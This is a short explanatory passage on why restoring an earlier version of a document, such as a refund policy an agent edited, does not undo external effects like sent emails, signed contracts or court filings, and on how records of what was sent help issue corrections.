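Version history can restore the owner's copy of the refund policy in seconds, including any sentence the agent deleted. If the policy is on a web page, new visitors will see the restored text. Customers who received the wrong version by email still have it, because restoring the document doesn't undo external effects such as sent emails.

The document's history can still help the owner correct the mistake. If the firm keeps an exact copy of each version it sends, with the date and the recipients, she can find out who received the wrong deadline and send them a correction that states what has changed. Without those records, she may have to write to every customer. Restoring an earlier draft of a signed contract doesn't change what the parties agreed, so they would normally have to sign an amendment. A lawyer who finds an invented citation after filing can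 submit a correction, but the court and the other side may already have spent hours looking for the case.
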